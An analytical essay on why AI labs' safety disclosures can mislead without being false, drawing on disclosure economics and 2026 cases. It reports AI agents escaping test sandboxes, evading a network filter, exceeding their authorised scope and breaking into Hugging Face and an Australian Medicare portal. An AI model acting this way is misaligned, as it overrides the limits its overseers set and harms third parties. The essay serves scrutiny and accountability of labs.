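A lab cannot get away with lying in a verifiable disclosure, so it can only choose how much to reveal. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates the consequence with boxes of apples. A box can hold up to 100, and only the seller knows how many are inside. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", she assumes exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Any seller with apples therefore does best to state the true number. Economists call this **unravelling**, because the sellers with the best news disclose first, and each disclosure lowers buyers' estimate of the sellers who are still silent.

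Grossman's argument about disclosure holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again, but its assumptions are demanding. The seller must know the quality of what he sells, and the buyer must know that he does. Disclosure must be free to make and free to check. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world. The theory doesn't cover this claim, because nobody can verify "best" without more detail. "Industry-leading safety" has the same defect. If a lab reports how many jailbreaks its testers found, how long they worked and what counted as success, an outsider with access could check the report.

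Grossman also considered quality that is too hard to describe or verify. A seller can then offer a warranty against an event everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down, and buyers become suspicious of a seller who offers less than full cover. An AI lab could agree to pay for specified harms. The theory fits AI labs less well because Grossman assumed that the chance of the event depended only on the seller's quality, while the chance of a cyberattack also depends on attackers and on how customers set up the model.

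*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached a similar result for a persuasion game, in which a salesman or regulated firm chooses which facts to show a decision maker. If communication is free and the decision maker can detect anything withheld, she should adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that missing information is very unfavourable. The firm's best response is to reveal everything. But in another version of the game, the firm reports its most favourable facts and withholds the rest.

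The credibility of a lab's safety statement depends heavily on whether readers can detect missing results. A reader who knows that a lab ran a particular test can ask why the result is missing. If she doesn't know which tests the lab ran, it can publish ten good results from a set of thirty without her noticing the omissions.

### When silence has an innocent explanation

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) drops the assumption that disclosure is free. In his model, a manager knows something about his company's value and decides whether to publish it. Publishing has a cost, commonly interpreted as the harm done when competitors use what he reveals. He therefore publishes only news that is better than some threshold.

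Suppose that lab quality is uniform from 0 to 100, that outsiders value a lab at its expected quality, and that disclosure costs 10 points of that value. Let *t* be the quality at which a lab is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. If it speaks, outsiders value it at *t*, and it keeps *t* − 10. If it stays silent, they value it at the average of all the silent labs, which is *t*/2. Setting the two equal gives

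*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

Labs with a quality below 20 stay silent, and outsiders value them at 10, the average for silent labs. A lab at 25 discloses because it would keep 15, which is more than the 10 it would get by staying silent. A lab at 15 would keep only 5 if it disclosed, so it stays silent. In this example, assuming that every silent lab has a quality of 0 is too harsh, and assuming 50 is far too generous.

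The threshold rises with the cost of disclosure. If disclosure were free, the threshold would fall to 0 and Grossman's result would hold again. If it cost 30, labs below 60 would stay silent, and their silence would be much weaker evidence of poor quality. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarises this relationship and Verrecchia's later result that companies with more precise information withhold less, because withholding it harms them more.

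Labs have real disclosure costs, since security details can help attackers, but these costs excuse only some omissions. Knowing how many hours of testing a lab paid for, for example, is unlikely to help an attacker. The costs can also disappear. OpenAI's reason for withholding the names of the products that Astra broke into weakens once their makers have repaired the flaws. Zhu, in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, points out that the threshold for disclosure should fall as the cost falls, which could explain why companies sometimes report late.

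Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) gives a different reason for silence. In its model, publishing costs nothing, but some managers have no information to publish, and outsiders can't distinguish them from managers who are withholding bad news. Suppose half of all labs haven't run a certain test, and results among the others are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The same kind of calculation shows that labs with results below about 41 stay silent. If only one lab in ten hasn't run the test, the threshold drops to about 24. A rule that made every lab run the test would therefore lead labs to publish more bad results even if publication stayed voluntary, because a silent lab could no longer plausibly claim to have no result.

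When a lab leaves something out, the reader can ask how much of a burden publishing it would have been and whether the lab could plausibly not know it. If the burden was small and the lab almost certainly had the information, she should come close to the extreme scepticism in Milgrom's model, where the reader assumes the worst about anything withheld.

### How people respond to disclosure in experiments

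Unravelling depends on readers assuming the worst when a company is silent, and laboratory evidence suggests that many people don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants played a disclosure game. The sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either revealed it truthfully or stayed silent. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

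If everyone in the laboratory game reasoned like Grossman's apple buyer, receivers would guess 1 when a sender stayed silent, and senders would reveal every higher number. Instead, senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld less favourable ones. Many receivers guessed too high after silence unless they had repeated feedback about the true numbers, so senders could benefit from hiding a low number. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would guess. People who read safety disclosures get little feedback of this kind, and a lab with a professional communications staff may predict their reactions at least as well as the senders in the game predicted receivers' guesses.

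Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, tested whether people use information well when they receive it. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on loan applications and ten on whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could rely on their own judgement or choose one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones, which the researchers called lemons, 15% of the time. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons.

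Some participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, participants also saw an accuracy score. A low score always meant a lemon, but a third of the lemons had high scores because they did well on tests and failed in practice. With full disclosure, participants also saw the quality of each system's training data, which identified every lemon. The researchers tried full disclosure only with nine lemons.

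Partial disclosure helped when there were three or six lemons. Participants earned 30 coins per correct answer, or up to 300 per ten-question task. Those who saw accuracy scores earned about 36 more coins per task than those who saw only names when there were three lemons, and 24 more when there were six. They didn't use AI more often, but they chose better systems when they did. With nine lemons, the gain was only 8 coins and could have been chance. Full disclosure raised earnings by about 91 coins in that setting. Participants still delegated only 58% of their decisions, even though they could identify a system that was right nine times out of ten.

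True but incomplete information about a product can be useful, especially if it exposes some of the worst products. It is less useful when most products are bad and many of the bad ones carry the same favourable label as the good ones. "We tested for biological risk" could be such a label if labs can use it whether their tests were thorough or superficial.

The experiment can't show whether real companies would disclose, because Erlei and colleagues simulated the sellers, fixed the prices and made every label accurate. It also concerned ordinary accuracy, and participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. A regulator or insurer assessing the risk of a rare catastrophe has a much harder task. Erlei and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosure changed sellers' behaviour in other markets. Prominent hygiene grades improved restaurants' practices, for example,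 but public report cards in healthcare also encouraged providers to select their patients.

### The pauses of 2026 as signals

Some acts give readers better evidence than talk does. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), in *Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adapted a classification of costly signals from international relations to AI. It distinguishes four kinds of cost:

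- Tied hands: a public commitment that would be embarrassing or expensive to break, such as a promise to test every model before release.
- Sunk costs: a price paid at the start that the lab can't recover, such as building a testing facility.
- Instalment costs: a price that the lab keeps paying, such as continuous outside verification.
- Reducible costs: a price paid at the start that the lab may later earn back, such as research into more interpretable models that also turn out to be better products.

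In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted profitable work and gave safety reasons. Readers can ask what each lab gave up by interrupting its work, who could verify the interruption, and whether a careless lab would have done the same.

OpenAI's August pause followed a serious accident. The newsletter AI Central reports that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a test environment in July and spent three days inside the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had disabled some safety systems for the test. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, it then paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. It held back its largest planned run of this type until 28 August.

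OpenAI couldn't recover the two weeks of training time it lost, though it could offset part of the loss by giving the idle chips other work. Two weeks is also short compared with the six-week delay that Amodei later called substantial. Employees could see whether the training had stopped, but customers and regulators would have needed access to the company's records. The timing weakens the signal further, because a careless lab whose agents had just broken into another company would also want to find the leak, calm legislators and limit its legal exposure.

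OpenAI paused again in September, with a broader commitment. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company stopped other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools. An agent had evaded a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. An open-ended pause is an instalment cost because every further week delays the next product. The public condition for resuming also ties the company's hands, but only loosely, because OpenAI decides when it is confident. Outsiders again had to take the company's word that the work had stopped.

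The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October and that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. By shelving it, OpenAI gave up sales and made it easier for rivals to compete. Outsiders could see that the model was not on sale, but they could not see the test results or how firm the October date had been. A careless lab would have been tempted to release the model with a warning, but it might also have held the model back to avoid complaints, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI can also recover some of the lost sales by selling a repaired version.

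Anthropic's interruption is the hardest to assess from outside. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. The pause presumably slowed work on some valuable skills, but Anthropic decided which environments counted as higher-risk, and customers could not see the pause's effects. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. It therefore had much the same reasons to stop as OpenAI, whether or not it was being careful.

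If 90% of careful labs and 70% of careless ones would pause after such an accident, a reader who starts out 50% confident that a lab is careful should move only to about 56% when it pauses. If 60% of careful labs but only 20% of careless ones would shelve a nearly finished model, she should move to 75% when a lab shelves one. The assumed rates are guesses, and a reader who thinks customers would have rejected GPT-6.1 Astra anyway should raise the 20%. A pause that a lab began before any accident, and that an outside auditor confirmed, would be stronger evidence than any of these acts.

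### The argument over motives

By late September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were calling for regulation and independent testing. Sources in the Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) suggested that they could gain influence before the American midterm elections and investors' favour before the companies' expected stock market listings.

The critics in the report make different accusations. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thinks the largest labs are using safety to build a "moat" against smaller competitors. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, such as AI's use in warfare. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, fears the danger as much as the companies say they do, but he believes their statements weaken the political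 will to act on it. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, notes that the companies haven't asked for more oversight from that centre and instead propose to choose their own evaluators. He now works for an independent evaluation lab, so he has a professional interest in how evaluators are chosen.

Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years. This is a fair answer to the charge that the listing explains everything, because the company's position is older than the listing, but it doesn't rule out a long-standing commercial interest in the rules. OpenAI can't claim the same consistency, since AI Central reports that it had only just dropped its opposition to four California bills. Its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed instead to the recent pause in training and told Associated Press that safe development "starts with what companies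 like ours do ourselves". Pausing training is a better reply than a slogan, although this pause has the weaknesses already described.

A signal can be informative even when the sender's motive is selfish. Spence's applicants study to earn higher wages, and they needn't think of themselves as signalling. But motives affect how many careless labs will imitate the careful ones. If investors reward companies that sound cautious, more careless companies will sound cautious before a share sale, and the reader moves from the 10% case in the opening example towards the 60% case.

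Rolfes's moat raises a separate problem, because a costly signal of care has to be cheaper for careful labs than for careless ones, whereas compliance rules may just be cheaper for large labs. AI Central argues that big labs can absorb the expense of lawyers and auditors, and that developers who release their models' weights for anyone to run have no central organisation in which to place an evaluator. If that is right, a large lab that supports such rules has shown mainly that it can afford them. The newsletter overstates its case when it says that none of the proposed measures would address how labs isolate their tests, because an auditor with enough access could examine that isolation.

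Companies also risk little by supporting regulation that seems unlikely to pass. President Trump had dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX", so the companies could endorse strict federal rules without much fear of having to obey them soon. They did risk annoying an administration whose goodwill is valuable to them, which makes the endorsement somewhat more credible than a statement that risks nothing. A lab that agreed to let someone else choose its evaluators and let them publish without its approval would be taking a risk that a careless lab has more reason to avoid than a careful one.

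## Finding what a disclosure leaves out

A lab can mislead its readers without writing anything false, because it decides when to publish and what its terms mean. An omission often leaves a trace, such as a long gap between two dates or a phrase that differs from last year's version. The checklist below gives a documented case for each of six kinds of omission.

| How a true disclosure can mislead | Documented case | Trace to look for |
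|---|---|---|
| Late timing | OpenAI told an Australian agency about a breach 83 days after it happened | Separate dates for the event, the lab's discovery of it and the first notice to anyone else |
| Changed definitions | Anthropic replaced a threshold two weeks after calling it hard to rule out | Different wording under the same label in two dated versions |
| Ambiguous wording | Anthropic's threshold for automated research had two possible readings | A later "clarification", or a phrase such as "no evidence" |
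| Redaction | Anthropic published the "external-facing version" of a risk report | Marked gaps, or a mention of a fuller internal version |
| Tests chosen by the lab | Anthropic replaced tests that its own policy had named | Tests in the framework that don't appear in the results |
| Silence about internal models | The agent in the Australian breach was internal to OpenAI | Claims limited to "released" or "deployed" models |

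### Late timing

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an Australian government website that publishes aggregate figures on health spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Australian case from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November. The main dates for the Hugging Face case come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

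| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| OpenAI identifies its own agents | By 12 August | 20 July |
| Victim knows of the breach | 11 September, from an email OpenAI sent the day before | By 16 July |
| Public learns of the breach | 24 September, from the prime minister | 16 July, from Hugging Face |

OpenAI's email came 83 days after the Medicare breach. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI may not have known about the breach, which it found in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". For at least the other 29 days, it knew and did not tell the agency. This second delay is harder to excuse and was well over California's 15-day limit for critical safety incidents, although the breach may not have met the state's definition.

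OpenAI sent the email, about a "security vulnerability", to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. Agency staff opened it almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but rated the incident's impact as "low". The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September. The agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so both the agency and the lab wanted to control the timing of publication. A hearing on the breach followed on 6 October.

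Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report its breach of an Australian health department website, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). OpenAI offered the agency a briefing and supporting evidence, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information. Australia's security agencies had not detected the intrusion, so OpenAI might have avoided any criticism by keeping quiet. It therefore deserves some credit for reporting the breach, even though it did so late.

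Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack first. OpenAI worked out that its agents were probably responsible four days later, nine days after the attack began, so it could not have admitted this earlier. But a lab that takes nine days to notice its own agents attacking another company has a monitoring problem, and a reader would miss that problem if the lab's account started on 20 July. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* puts OpenAI's public admission in late July, and outside investigators published their own findings in August.

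Readers should check such dates against a second source. KBIA dated the Medicare breach 18 July, which would make OpenAI's delay look a month shorter than it was according to the Australian documents. Asianet Newsable gave 18 June, which is consistent with the documents because the United States was still a day behind Australia.

OpenAI announced new disclosure deadlines in September. An Australian official's email, citing news reports, described them as six business days for incidents that are "ready for disclosure" and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Under American securities rules, CNA explains, listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. In both cases the company influences when the deadline period begins, so a reader needs the date the company first learned of the incident.

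### What listed companies withhold

Two breaches can't show how companies usually choose what to reveal. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, studied 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They sorted the attacks into three groups:

- Disclosed (143 attacks): the company reported the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time.
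- Withheld (47 attacks): the company had known for at least two days and stayed silent until an outsider discovered the attack.
- Immaterial (86 attacks): the company said the attack was too small to matter.

Amir and colleagues then compared each company's share price with the wider market. After a disclosed attack, shares fell by an average of 0.33% in three days and 0.72% in a month, both small enough to be chance. When an outsider exposed a withheld attack, shares fell by 1.47% in three days and 3.56% in a month. They concluded that companies disclose milder attacks and hide more severe ones.

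Other measures also suggest, though less strongly, that withheld attacks were more severe than disclosed ones. Withheld attacks averaged 4.92 on a ten-point severity index, compared with 4.32 for disclosed attacks. The companies' own damage estimates averaged 1.81% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones, but only 32 estimates were available and the difference could be due to chance.

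The study also estimates how suspicious investors must be before a manager will speak. It uses Dye's model, in which outsiders can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news. Disclosing an attack costs the company the full damage. Staying silent costs it only the damage investors expect from a hidden attack, multiplied by the chance they give to there being one. A manager at the threshold finds the two costs equal:

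threshold loss = (chance that the manager is hiding an attack) × (average loss from hidden attacks)

If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and the threshold, the threshold is twice their average, or 2 × 0.72% = 1.44%. Dividing this by the 3.56% average for withheld attacks gives about 40%. Managers therefore tend to disclose an attack only once investors think there is a 40% chance they are hiding one. The same calculation with the three-day figures gives 45%.

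The main weakness is that nobody can count the attacks that never came to light. Those that did come to light may be unusually severe, since a large theft is harder to hide. Investors may have punished the concealment as well as the damage, although Amir and colleagues report that their results held when they allowed for this. These companies were victims of attacks, whereas OpenAI's agents carried out attacks themselves, so the percentages don't apply directly to AI labs.

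The importance of being watched does transfer to AI labs. Companies that disclosed had an average of 14 financial analysts following them, compared with 10 for companies that withheld, and had reported far fewer weaknesses in their financial controls. Leading labs attract more attention than most companies in the study, but much of it goes to their released products, and an agent running inside a lab is harder for outsiders to watch.

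Companies most often justify silence by calling an attack immaterial. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary by Amir, Levi and Livne, suggests that the real reason is probably fear of lawsuits, which follow disclosure almost automatically. In later work (2019), the same researchers found that managers tended to trade on news of an attack before disclosing it when disclosure was more at their discretion, and were less likely to do so when state law clearly required them to report it.

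### Changed definitions

Anthropic's policy changes are unusually easy to follow because the company keeps old versions online. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". This meant it would specify, before training an ASL-3 model, the capabilities that required ASL-4 protections and the tests that would give early warning of those capabilities.

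Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. By then, its policy included general capability thresholds for ASL-4, but Obsolete found that it lacked the detailed warning tests Anthropic had promised in 2023. Anthropic still announced that it had ruled out a need for ASL-4. A reader who remembered the promise could easily have assumed that this conclusion rested on tests specified in advance.

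An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed the levels to mean increasingly strict sets of safeguards. Anthropic no longer had to define each set ahead of time. The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at will, since revisions need the board's approval. Anthropic's summary of past versions did not mention that it had dropped the promise to define each level ahead of time, but the change appeared in a linked **redline**, a copy of the policy with every alteration marked.

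Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard about a week before activating it. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revised footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic (2026) lists this as a minor revision on its policy updates page. The exclusion may be realistic, but an employee with access to the weights is one of the more obvious thieves, and readers can't tell from the name "ASL-3" that the standard excludes the most skilled ones.

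The pause commitment had been much more prominent. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's submission to the British government, called this "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. In remarks for the UK's AI safety summit, Anthropic said that missing the policy's deadlines should directly affect a company's ability to train models and ship products on time. The May 2025 version still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

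The earlier promise to pause had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace it through the policy's footnotes. In 2023 it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened it to cover any competitor that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise was therefore always conditional, and became more so before Anthropic dropped it. But Anthropic had advertised the promise far more than the exception, and Williams and Freund say the company failed to correct people who thought the promise was binding.

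Besides its argument that a careful lab shouldn't fall behind careless ones, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

- The thresholds were harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models arrived before they finished.
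- The American government had moved slowly on AI safety and was giving priority to competitiveness.
- Some of the protections needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND had described its top security level as "currently not possible".

Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could comply easily, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

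The old policy could also have made Anthropic's disclosures less reliable, because admitting that a model had reached a threshold might have forced the company to stop work. Version 3.0 reduces that pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the company for giving up hard commitments but still thinks that breaking them officially shows more integrity than breaking them silently later. Williams and Freund began with a negative view and became more positive, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports. These are good reasons to prefer an open revision to a secret one, but they don't help a regulator or customer who had relied on the pause.

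A change to the threshold for automated AI research received less attention. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached "AI R&D-4", the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. Reaching the threshold would have required Anthropic to identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced AI R&D-4 with a higher threshold and dropped that requirement.

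Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised, and Williams and Freund expect its new risk reports to cover some of the same topics. Even so, a statement that a model was below the research threshold would have meant something different in March than in early February.

### Ambiguous wording and chosen tests

The new research threshold was unclear. Version 3.0 referred to a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or only doubling researchers' productivity. The difference could be large, since researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computing time. Five weeks later, Anthropic said in version 3.1 that it meant the pace of progress. Until Anthropic published this correction, careful readers could have drawn different conclusions from the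 same finding.

OpenAI's email to the Australian agency contains a more common ambiguity. OpenAI wrote that its review had found "no evidence" that the agent accessed patient records or personal information. This is a weaker claim than saying the agent did not access them, because it depends on how complete OpenAI's records were. Agency staff checked their own logs against OpenAI's account, and KBIA reports that the government was not confident about what the agent had done until a technical briefing on 22 September.

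A lab can also influence a result through its choice of test. Anthropic's 2023 policy listed the tasks it would use to test whether a model could operate autonomously. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced those tasks in its latest evaluation without first updating the policy. It believed the new tasks were a better test and that the policy was unclear about whether the change required an update. That may be true, but a lab that changes a test after training a model can, in principle, choose one the model will fail and so make the model appear less capable.

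The same review disclosed that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. These include best-of-N, which gives the model several attempts and keeps the best answer, and asking the model to reason step by step. A model tested without these techniques may look less capable, and so safer, than it would be if a determined user applied them. Anthropic thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. Anthropic had recorded the problem in an internal report, so readers of the original results could not have known to allow for it. A reader can look for this kind of gap by asking how many attempts the model had and whether the testers were trying to make it succeed.

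Anthropic volunteered these faults and the fact that it had finished an evaluation three days late. A lab that publishes no such review may have made more mistakes, so counting admitted faults would penalise the more candid company.

### Models used only inside the company

A lab may use an internal model for months before outsiders read anything about it, and may never publish a system card for it. Information Age describes the agent involved in the Medicare breach as an internal one without the safeguards typical of public models. Even a perfect system card for every product OpenAI sold would not have warned the Australian government about this agent.

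American law leaves much of this to the companies. CNA found no general federal duty for developers to disclose dangerous behaviour they discover in testing, unless something else, such as a data breach or an effect on investors, triggers a report. California's rules on internal use, described earlier, are an exception, but the public does not see the summaries companies file.

Williams and Freund consider it a real improvement that Anthropic's risk reports cover its riskier internal models, and say that no other frontier lab explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. But Anthropic decides which internal models qualify. If a report mentions no internal models, the reader can't tell whether none qualified or the company judged a borderline case in its own favour. Anthropic could remove some of the doubt by stating how many internal models it had assessed, even without naming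 them.

### When secrecy protects people

Labs have good reasons to withhold some facts. Before the agency took the Medicare portal offline on 15 September, a full account of how the agent entered it would have helped criminals repeat the attack. Early accounts of an incident can also be wrong, and a company may need several days to understand what happened.

The longer a company waits to disclose a problem, the less plausible it is that repairs explain the delay. Amir and colleagues contrast two breaches of customer data. Sony said it delayed disclosure briefly in 2011 because it needed to fix vulnerabilities. Target disclosed its 2013 breach three weeks late, after outsiders had discovered it, and did not directly give repairs as the reason.

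To judge whether an omission protects security or reputation, a reader can ask what an attacker could do with the missing fact. An attacker could have used the method of entry in the OpenAI breach, but not the date on which the company first recorded it, which shows how long the company waited. Labs can usually also publish the number of incidents, their severity and the type of safeguard that failed without helping attackers. They can often describe protections in outline. In 2024, Anthropic published a long list of planned security controls, including decoy copies of model weights to catch thieves, without revealing where it would put the decoys.

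Anthropic lists four grounds for redacting its risk reports: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. Of these, public safety most clearly covers details useful to attackers. Intellectual property is a legitimate commercial interest, but it could also cover an embarrassing account of how the company trained a model. If Anthropic marked each redaction with its ground, readers could at least see how much of the missing text it had withheld for safety.

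Several partial remedies let someone check the withheld material without giving it to attackers. One is confidential filing, as in California, which gives officials the details. It works only if the right officials read them. The Medicare notice sat unopened in a public inbox before the agency rated it low-impact, and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI's email.

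An independent reviewer can read the full text and report whether the redactions change the conclusions. Anthropic's policy requires such a review only when a model is extremely capable and Anthropic itself considers the report "significantly redacted". Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, has also been able to request an outside review and approve the reviewer. Staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted reports and anonymously flag suspected violations of the policy.

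An outside authority can also decide whether a delay is justified. Amir and colleagues note that only enforcement agencies investigating an attack could require a company to stay silent about it, and they found no such request in any of the 47 withheld cases. A lab that delays a disclosure for security reasons could name the authority that agreed to the delay and the date it ends.

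## Scoring and comparing labs' safety documents

Comparing two versions of one lab's policy can take a careful reader hours, and few regulators, insurers or customers can do this for every lab they deal with. Researchers have begun comparing policies across the industry and publishing the results as scores, grades and counts. Their methods measure different things, so a lab can look better under one than another.

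### Safetywashing as a research question

In research, safetywashing began as a narrower idea than the one used in arguments about disclosure. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave dozens of models a general capability score based on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They found that results on many safety benchmarks, which are standard tests meant to show how safe a model is, closely tracked that score. A lab could therefore raise its safety scores by training a more capable model, then present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety.

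Later work applies "safety-washing" and similar terms to what companies write. Reviewers for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) used the term to criticise companies that promote their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) discusses the older term "ethics-washing", used for companies that invoke ethics to improve their reputation without letting it constrain them. Ren and colleagues could test their suspicion with a correlation, but a document is harder to test because there is no agreed measure of a lab's safety to compare it with.

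### Checking frameworks against a list

The most detailed scoring of safety frameworks comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each company receives one of seven scores on each criterion, from 0% if its framework doesn't mention it to 100% if the framework meets the highest possible standard. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

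Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that combined the best-scoring passage on every criterion from all twelve frameworks would reach 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting promises their competitors have already made. On some criteria, such as a commitment to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, all twelve companies scored 0%.

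Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational, and Anthropic's score of 34% doesn't mean that it manages a third of its risks. They assess whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could score well with a capability threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model.

Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. They published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check any of them. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates that came third. This is a possible conflict of interest, which the paper discloses. The sample leaves out six companies, including Mistral, that promised at the Seoul summit to publish a framework but had not done so. Because they receive no score, they look better in the ranking than companies that published a framework and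 scored low.

### How one passage becomes a percentage

xAI's framework sets a limit on the harm it wants to avoid from misuse: more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. One criterion asks whether a company has at least described its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, for every type of risk. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50%, because it set no tolerance for losing control of an AI system. The passage then passes through four rounds of averaging.

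| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average with two criteria that ask for probabilities, on which xAI scored 0% | (50 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 | 16.7% |
| Add the process for setting the tolerance (weight 20%), on which xAI scored 0% | 0.80 × 16.7 + 0.20 × 0 | 13.3% |
| Add the use of measurable thresholds (weight 65%), on which xAI scored 25% | 0.35 × 13.3 + 0.65 × 25 | 20.9% |
| Average with the other three areas, on which xAI scored 22%, 5% and 16% | (22 + 20.9 + 5 + 16) ÷ 4 | 16% |

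The passage contributes about 1.2 of xAI's 16 points. If xAI added a paragraph on loss of control and the researchers raised its score for this criterion to 75%, the score Meta received, xAI's total would rise by about 0.6 points without any other change at the company.

Scorers also have to make fine judgements, and two similar sentences can receive different scores. On one criterion about probability, OpenAI earned 10% for defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, although it gave no probability. xAI's definition also has figures for deaths and damage, but xAI earned 0%. The difference may have a good reason, such as the gap on loss of control, and it affects xAI's total by only about 0.2 points.

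Changing a weight low in the scoring structure has little effect on a lab's total score. For example, raising the weight for setting a risk tolerance from 35% to 70% and cutting the weight for measurable thresholds to 30% would lower xAI's total from 16% to 15%.

Changing an area's weight can alter the ranking. Anthropic leads OpenAI mainly because of governance, where it scored 49% to OpenAI's 35%. Stelling and colleagues give governance a weight of 25%. If that weight fell below about 19%, with the difference split equally among the other three areas, OpenAI would come first. At 15%, OpenAI would score 33.0% and Anthropic 32.3%. No choice of weights could put Cohere above either of them, because it scored lower in all four areas. The large gaps in the ranking are therefore much more reliable than the order of labs with similar scores.

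### Counting changes that labs don't announce

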